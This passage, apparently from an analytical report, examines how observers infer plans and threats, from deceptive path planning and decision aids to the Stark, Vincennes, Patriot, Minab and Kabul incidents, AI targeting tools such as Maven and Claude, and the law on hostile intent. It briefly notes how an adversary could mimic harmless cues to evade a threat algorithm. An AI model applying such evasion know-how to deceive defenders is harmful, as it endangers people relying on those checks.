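An observer who meets the same opponent repeatedly can also learn from experience. In simulations from *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a neural network was given roughly the first half of each route, predicted the goal and was then given the correct answer. Over 400 encounters, it became much better at recognising the goals of agents with a fixed way of deceiving. An opponent that anticipated how the network would learn stayed deceptive for far longer, but it had the unusual advantage of receiving the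 network's probabilities after every encounter. The network also had an advantage in being given the true goal each time, since guards do not always find out where a vehicle was really going. This kind of learning might help against regular smuggling, but hardly against an attack that happens once.

### Whether to ask

Often the simplest way to resolve ambiguity is to question the agent. Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2014) propose a rule for when to do so in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints*. The observer has a deadline for responding and a minimum probability for accepting a plan. The program uses past cases to estimate how long it will take to narrow the possibilities to one plan. It also counts how often agents have chosen each plan in similar circumstances. If it has seen one plan 20 times and the only alternative 5 times, it gives them probabilities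 of 0.8 and 0.2.

| | A plan reaches the threshold | No plan reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition expected by the deadline | Keep watching | Waiting is possible, but risky if the estimate is wrong |
| Recognition expected too late | Respond to the most probable plan | Ask the agent |

Suppose the program expects to need 21 more time steps but the deadline is in 15, and the best plan has a probability of 0.8, below the threshold of 0.9. The observer should then ask. Fagundes and colleagues checked in a small simulation that the time estimates stabilise as cases accumulate, but they did not test whether the rule leads to better decisions.

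The rule suits an assistant that should avoid bothering its user, but it fits threat assessment less well. If a boat is harmless with probability 0.95, "harmless" passes the threshold and the program doesn't ask, even though a 5% chance of an attack would easily justify a radio call. The estimates also come from past behaviour, so an agent that deliberately stays ambiguous can keep the program waiting for evidence that never comes.

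Fagundes and colleagues warn that agents may ignore questions, answer slowly or give wrong information, and that in hostile surroundings an adversary may exploit the messages. Questioning an agent also reveals that someone is watching, which can change the behaviour the observer is trying to judge. Suppose 50% of attacking boats swerve suddenly as they approach a warship, but only 5% of harmless ones do, so an attacker is ten times as likely to swerve. If the warship uses a loudspeaker and 60% of harmless boats swerve in alarm, while still only 50% of attackers swerve, a swerve becomes slight evidence that the boat is harmless. An officer who kept using the old figures could mistake a frightened crew for attackers.

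## How do experienced officers judge threats, and do decision aids help?

The crews of two US warships misjudged aircraft in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months of each other. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark thought an attacking aircraft was harmless, and 37 of them died. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Both ships had tracked the aircraft accurately, but the crews misinterpreted the tracks or did not look at them.

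### The attack on the Stark

The Stark was on patrol in international waters during the Iran-Iraq War. According to investigation papers released by the U.S. Navy (2018), staff officers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Iraqi aircraft had flown two ship-attack profiles in the Gulf that morning.

In the evening an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew south, and another US ship broadcast the fighter's position every few minutes. An operator on the Stark tracked it continuously from about 21:01. The tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence, assumed the fighter would fly past, and his team prepared to collect data for a routine report. At 21:03 an operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer replied "No, wait". About two minutes later the fighter turned towards the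 Stark from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody noticed. The officer saw the change of course at about 21:07, roughly when the pilot fired the first of two missiles. That missile hit the ship two minutes later.

The watch had expected the fighter to come no closer than 11 nautical miles. That distance was a poor reason to feel safe, because the fighter's Exocet missiles had a range of about 38 nautical miles. The closest point of approach is a weak cue to threat when an aircraft carries long-range missiles.

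The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* (1988) treats the Navy's investigation as more authoritative than a parallel one by Congress, because the Navy cross-examined all the participants, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted men. But the Navy blacked out the investigator's opinions, so the released papers contain a better account of what the crew did than of why they did it.

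### An airliner taken for a fighter

After the attack on the USS Stark, US commanders received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In effect, a captain could now fire with less certainty that an attack was coming.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner was 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship. Three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

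| | What the ship's systems recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,950 feet at missile launch | The aircraft was descending |
| Identification signal | A code of a kind that civil and military aircraft both use | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | The aircraft had left its route for an attack position |
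| Speed | A gradual rise to about 385 knots | The aircraft was speeding up |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the device that read identification signals kept reading signals from the area around the airfield, where it could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

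The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They began 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and the operator who made most of them had a readout that showed the altitude rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered two simpler possibilities, that the operator misread the display or that he called out distances and others took them for altitudes. The tapes don't show which explanation is correct.

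The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own readout. The large screen that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time and was set to show the gunboats anyway. When another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of it may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe doubted that it had settled the issue. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. All three thought he had acted reasonably given the information he had.

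About 18 miles away, the captain of USS Sides judged the same aircraft harmless. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, what earlier flights had done, and its lack of radar emissions. The Vincennes crew had also noticed the lack of emissions but discounted it because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The captain of the Sides had an easier decision, since he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for him.

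The mistaken account persisted after the event. One operator on the Vincennes remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the falling airliner did not reach until 33 seconds after the missile hit it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (1988), Crowe first announced that the plane had been diving and was outside its air corridor.

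### Officers in a simulated control room

Fogarty recommended studying stress and finding a way to show altitude on the large screen. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to change the displays and give their operators psychological tests, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (1988). Both cases then prompted the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), according to Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly's *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (1996).

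They first measured how well officers did with simulated versions of the existing displays. Twelve serving officers worked in six pairs, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, and Navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest. The pairs made an average of 14 errors, apparently per scenario, that could lead to loss of life or serious political embarrassment, and took only half the actions that the rules of engagement required.

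Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to prepare a defence in time. Only two involved wrongly opening fire, and these were errors because the officers had skipped identification or warnings, whether or not the aircraft was hostile. An aid that reminded officers of overdue steps could therefore prevent many of these errors without improving their ability to tell an attacker from an airliner. Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to overloaded memory and attention. This is plausible with a dozen contacts to follow, but they did not test it by varying the number of contacts.

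*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype that the Navy built in response. It plots each aircraft's speed, altitude, course and range over time, and shows the reach of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's. On the older consoles, officers had to remember an aircraft's altitude from a minute earlier and compare it with the current one to tell whether it was descending. Other parts of the display rank the tracks, remind the officer of actions due, and list evidence for and against the current assessment. An officer who looked at a plot of Flight 655's altitude would have easily seen that it was climbing.

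The researchers then had experienced officers run scenarios with and without the prototype, and planned to compare their errors, situation awareness, communications and opinions. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, call the system successful overall but give no figures. They add that experienced users found its method of ranking threats too simple, which led to a new series of studies on how officers judge threats.

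### Templates and explanations

Participants in these studies averaged three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. Liebhaber and his colleagues identified 18 cues, and participants typically used 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six highest-weighted cues were, in order, country of origin, identification signal, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an airway and radar emissions. These weights measure which cues officers use, which may differ from the cues that best separate attackers from harmless aircraft.

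Officers seemed to begin by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a military jet. This guess gave them a template of cues to check, values to expect and a starting level of threat. They gave an aircraft a lower threat rating when it fitted its template well. A single surprising value among the six main cues often changed the rating, and officers paid more attention to such values than to the overall pattern.

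When a value did not fit their template, participants explained it away in about 36% of cases by giving it some other cause or the pilot a plausible purpose. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone switched templates. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes, and resembles what happened on the Vincennes.

However, explaining away one odd value is often correct. Suppose one in 1,000 aircraft that look like airliners is an attacker, and an unexpected altitude is ten times as likely from an attacker. The odd altitude raises the probability of an attack to only about 1%, so an officer who attributes it to air traffic control will nearly always be right. If two more independent oddities follow, each also ten times as likely from an attacker, the probability reaches 50%. An officer who explained each one separately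 and returned to the original template every time would still think an attack very unlikely.

The 36% therefore doesn't measure how biased the officers were. To do that, researchers would have to compare the officers' ratings with the correct probability as contradictory evidence built up.

### An algorithm that imitates officers

Liebhaber and Feher describe a rule-based algorithm that follows the same process:

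1. It starts from a template for the type of aircraft, with a baseline threat rating.
2. It checks the six main cues against the expected values.
3. An unexpected value reduces the template's "fit" by the weight of that cue, and an expected one increases it.
4. Each value also moves the threat rating up or down by an amount taken from experienced participants' judgements.
5. If all six values are as expected, it stops. Otherwise it checks further cues until the fit returns to 100% or no cues remain.

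Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. With an illustrative baseline of 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the slower aircraft would get 2.2 and the faster one 3.8 before other adjustments.

The six main cues don't include speed, course or closest point of approach, though. If an aircraft's origin, signal, altitude and other main cues all suit an airliner, the algorithm stops before it considers those three, so it could miss a turn like the Mirage's. This may be an accurate model of how busy officers judge threats, but an attacker who knew about it could pass as an airliner by imitating only the six main cues.

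The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants, and Liebhaber and Feher report that it performed within the range of the human ratings. Their p-value of 0.022 fits a correlation of 0.708 across ten data points, not 17, which suggests that they compared average ratings for about ten aircraft. With so few aircraft, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.93.

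Even a perfect correlation with officers' ratings would not show that the algorithm's ratings were accurate, and the same is true of classifiers trained on experts' labels. Some agreement was likely from the start because the algorithm's adjustments came from officers. A program that perfectly imitated the Stark's watch would have rated the Mirage as harmless until it was too late. The algorithm did give enemy aircraft higher ratings than friendly ones, which is some evidence of accuracy, but that test is easy if the enemy aircraft in a scenario behave as officers expect. The probabilistic threat models described earlier would also have to pass it.

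### Words, pictures or numbers

Air-defence officers said they had less confidence in numerical threat ratings, because numbers implied a precision that a subjective judgement doesn't have. They preferred "High", "Medium" and "Low", and thought three levels were enough. The proposed display uses these words, along with a graph of how the rating has changed and bars showing how much each cue has raised or lowered it. An officer could then see, for example, that a high rating came almost entirely from one report of a descent, and check that report first.

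The officers have a good case against a score such as 5.3 out of 7, which can't be checked, but their case is weaker against the probability of a defined event, such as an attack within ten minutes. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know whether "High" means 2% or 60%, and two officers may understand the word differently. In earlier interviews, air-defence officers had also asked for base rates, to show how typical an event was. Liebhaber and Feher cite studies in which people judged probabilities with less bias when the probabilities were shown graphically, so a display could show a probability without printing a precise figure.

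Somebody still has to choose the right base rate. More than a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, so an airliner would have been by far the most likely explanation for an unknown aircraft. But the U.S. Department of Defense lists eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the shooting, and Flight 655 was due to leave only twice a week. An officer who saw only the figures for that airfield might have grown more confident that the aircraft was a fighter, although a fighter on patrol is not necessarily attacking.

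*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* argues that the lack of a good way to display uncertainty hinders military decisions. It proposes testing uncertainty displays in simulated exercises where artificial intelligence helps to recognise targets.

### Help with attention, and reliance on advice

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested an aid that guides a commander's attention. Twenty-five students, with an average age of 22 and mostly in military training, used three drones to protect a simulated convoy. They watched several large screens while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and the researchers twice called them away to do something else. If a student had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the screen showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box.

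Each student did one run with the aid and one without. The score depended on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported. Students scored significantly higher with the aid overall, but the gain appeared only among those who did the unaided run first. Students who had the aid first scored about the same in both runs.

Practice could produce this pattern. If the aid and one practice run each add ten points, students who start without the aid gain 20 points in their second run. Those who start with it lose ten points when it is removed and gain ten from practice, so their score stays the same. The results are therefore consistent with an aid that helps about as much as one practice run, and also with an aid that helps only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues suggest giving the aid to only one of two groups, which would remove the effect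 of order. They found no significant difference in how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption.

The cues in this experiment pointed to real events but did not indicate what was hostile, and 88% of the students did not notice them. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether officers would rely too much on a program that rates threats. Testing that would require an aid that is sometimes wrong, with separate counts of how often officers follow its bad advice and how often they reject its good advice. The Vincennes crew made both kinds of mistake with their own equipment within a few minutes when they trusted an identification signal that belonged to another aircraft and overlooked a correct altitude reading.

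## How do these methods fare in real operations?

Armed forces publish very little about how well their systems infer plans or threats. Most of the public evidence comes from inquiries into mistakes. It mainly concerns identifying objects and choosing targets, neither of which requires recognising a plan. For example, a program can identify an aircraft as a fighter without estimating what the pilot intends to do, and it can recommend a building as a target without observing anyone's behaviour.

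### What deployed systems do

The Patriot air-defence system is a well-documented example of object identification. In the 2003 Iraq war, its computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the way crews operated the system as largely automatic.

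The Maven Smart System combines data for US commanders and recommends targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Maven works with Anthropic's language model Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". An intelligence assessment might include a forecast of what an enemy unit will do next, but the phrase doesn't establish that Claude made such forecasts or that they were accurate.

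Behaviour prediction appears mostly in requests for new software. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, was seeking proposals for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The unit wanted software that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports to reveal "predictive threat behaviors". The software should produce alerts with confidence scores and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

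The request describes what the Pentagon wants, but it is not evidence that any program can do it. Proposals were due on 24 September, and the unit does not appear to have announced an award or published test results since.

The requirements are also much more exact about speed than accuracy. They set no maximum rate of false alarms or missed threats, and they don't require the confidence scores to be calibrated. Vendors gain an advantage by proving better accuracy than existing systems or by testing on realistic cases, but they don't have to do either. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) makes the accuracy requirement sound slightly firmer than it is. Vendors must document their models well enough for the government to evaluate them, so officials may set limits later. The first demonstrations will use an unclassified test environment, which cannot show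 how well the software handles the classified reports it is meant to combine.

The Pentagon has wanted this kind of software for some time. An earlier request, listed by MITRE, was for a program that could classify entities and predict their future behaviour from hundreds of gigabytes of data a day. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025) still treated the feasibility of predictive threat analytics in space as something researchers should assess.

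### A Tornado classified as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base and did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

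The radar had detected a real object, so the main failure was in identification. Nobody judged intent separately. A missile flying at a radar has only one plausible purpose, so misclassifying the object as a missile also led to the wrong conclusion about its intent.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several contributing factors:

| Area | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq |
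| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| The battery's IFF | It lacked the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could not see the wider air picture |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
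| Airspace | The published route back to base took no account of where the Patriots were |

The missing codes made such an accident more likely, but they may not have mattered in this case. If the power failure silenced the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft could not have answered in the unencrypted mode either. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. The crew could not have known this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile.

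Eleven days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board's account implies that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a third incident, in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the aircraft. The attackers correctly recognised that a radar was targeting the F-16 but mistook it for an enemy radar.

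Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) during the same 30 days, so this was one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. But because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, even this low rate meant that two of these 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly.

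The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but that alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already made the final decision and had little information beyond the computer's classification. Other recommendations would have improved the evidence without requiring a program to infer what a pilot intends. The Defense Science Board wanted reliable IFF, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

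### Misidentifications since 2024

A similar failure of identification and procedure occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both aviators survived. In an investigation released a year later, the Navy blamed poor situation awareness in the ship's control room and too little training with the rest of the carrier group.

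The Israeli army's inquiry into the deaths of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024 describes an error closer to plan recognition. Officers believed they had seen a gunman on an aid truck and then assumed that cars travelling with the convoy were carrying Hamas fighters. The charity had coordinated its journey with the army, but the officers did not recognise the cars as the charity's and so misjudged their purpose. The army also found serious breaches of procedure and dismissed two officers.

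The deadliest of these cases is the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. It killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, and a preliminary assessment found the US at fault, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data, according to a New York Times report quoted by Futurism. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, according to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times. Investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not share information.

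The failure at Minab was therefore in identifying a fixed site and in procedure, and did not involve inferring a plan from behaviour. The people choosing targets relied on an old conclusion about a building because the evidence against it did not reach them.

Many people blamed AI for the school strike, partly because Maven and Claude had reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that they were wrong. The published accounts don't establish whether Maven proposed the school. A program that relied on the same outdated record could have recommended it with high confidence, but officers could also have chosen it from that record without any AI.

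### From a probability to permission

A threat estimate does not by itself permit anyone to open fire. The US Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005 allow forces to defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force against the United States, its forces or other designated people or property. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and whoever decides must consider all the facts known at the time. The definition sets no probability threshold, so two officers could agree that an attack is 30% likely and disagree about whether they may fire.

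Intent matters less once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile. US forces may then attack its members without waiting for threatening behaviour, and the main question becomes whether the observed agent belongs to that force.

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects places civilians normally use, such as schools, when their military use is in doubt. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets. The US has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 its Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain interprets the presumption about people as applying only when substantial doubt remains after the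 attacker has assessed the information.

None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for doubt. If any doubt ruled out an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful. If a probability just above 50% were enough, nearly half of the people attacked on that basis could be civilians.

Applying the earlier cost formula for acting on an alarm can lead to actions the law forbids. Suppose that a car bomb would kill 99 people and that destroying a harmless car would kill only its driver. If each death counts equally, the threshold for destroying the car is 1%. The formula would therefore support an attack at 2%, although 98% of the drivers killed on such evidence would be harmless. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must have good reason to believe that the car is a military target before weighing the expected harm to bystanders against the military advantage. A 2% risk does not meet that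 standard, though it can justify sending a patrol to stop the car.

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after observers wrongly concluded that a driver was preparing a bombing. They had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours and seen him make several stops and men load containers into the car. The military described the strike as self-defence, but the driver worked for an aid organisation and the containers held water.

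The observers could see the car and its movements well enough, but they inferred the wrong purpose. Few cars carry bombs, so an attack can still be unlikely even when a car shows several suspicious signs. The signs may not be independent, since a man delivering supplies will both make stops and load containers. Over eight hours, a busy driver is likely to do several things that could fit an attack, and observers who remember only those will overestimate the danger.

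*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) attributes the Kabul strike to automated analysis of movement patterns. The US Air Force inspector general publicly attributed it instead to errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The case is therefore much better evidence about the danger of inferring intent from behaviour than about automation.

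In Pakistan and Yemen, the US also carried out "signature strikes" on people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour resembled that of militants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Under that rule, almost any pattern of behaviour used to choose targets would seem to identify militants accurately.

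The same uncertainty about labels affects claims about Lavender, an Israeli program. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used it to score people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database. Mackiewicz gives Lavender a false-positive rate of 10–20%, which seems to mean that one or two of every ten people it flagged were not militants. Under the usual definition, the program would have flagged 10–20% of all civilians, or at least 200,000 people in a population of about two million, which is less plausible. Even a correct score would not establish who else was in a targeted person's house when a bomb hit it.

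### Speed, scale and human judgement

Military users have a good argument for automation when there is no time to think. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, even though such a system was poorly suited to Iraq. Peck adds that crews facing many missiles and drones must decide quickly where to use scarce and expensive interceptors. Without a fast program, a missile may get through in such attacks.

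The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects most strongly to weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. In 2021 it recommended banning them, along with autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand or predict. Where programs only advise, it wants people to keep making the legal judgements and to have enough time and information to do so. Even so, a human decision can be a weak safeguard. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and were free not to fire, but they had little basis for disagreeing with the computer.

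Defenders of automation reply that people make these mistakes too. Officials told the New York Times that the bombing of the school was ultimately human error, whatever the investigation concluded about AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human judgement is safe, but it doesn't show that adding a program makes the whole process safer. Semafor notes that automation also increases the possible number of strikes. If a program halved the share of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1% but allowed 500 strikes instead of 100, mistaken strikes would rise from two to five.

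### What a field test would have to measure

Comparing crews with and without a program would require a record of every track, including those that caused no alarm. Evaluators could run the program on live data without showing its output to the crew, and save each estimate before anyone knew the outcome. They would need to measure at least:

- false alarms per day
- missed attacks, and how much warning the program gave of the others
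- calibration for a defined event
- how crews decide with and without the program, especially when it is wrong
- performance when the IFF, a data link or the map is faulty.

False alarms are easier to measure than missed attacks because nearly all traffic is harmless, and air forces and airlines can usually confirm later what their own aircraft were doing. Real attacks are too rare for evaluators to measure misses well, so they would need exercises in which crews had secret orders and were free to deceive.

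Evaluators need many trials to show that an error is rare. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a new system would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 sorties, they would need about 61,500 sorties without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole Iraq campaign. Even then, they might not see an accident like the Tornado's, which required an IFF fault, a particular route and a battery with poor communications to coincide.

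Evaluators also have to find out what was true. The Defense Science Board had enough data from other sensors to confirm eight of the nine missile interceptions and called the ninth a probable success. An attacker's purpose is much harder to confirm than an interception. The Tornado inquiry had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both sides, who were allies. Investigators would rarely have as much evidence for a boat sunk off a hostile coast. Friendly-fire accidents are therefore easier to study than attacks on strangers, and are probably overrepresented in the public record.

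Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its classified report. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, more than 120 days after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not formally released its findings. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cites three sources who said that leaders had held off ordering a standard intelligence review needed to help explain the strike.

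Armed forces have good reason to hide which cues their systems use, since an opponent who knew them could imitate a harmless aircraft. Overall error rates would help that opponent much less. Mackiewicz proposes independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. These boards could explain individual accidents, but to calculate how often a system fails, they would also need records of the attacks it correctly detected and the many days when nothing happened.
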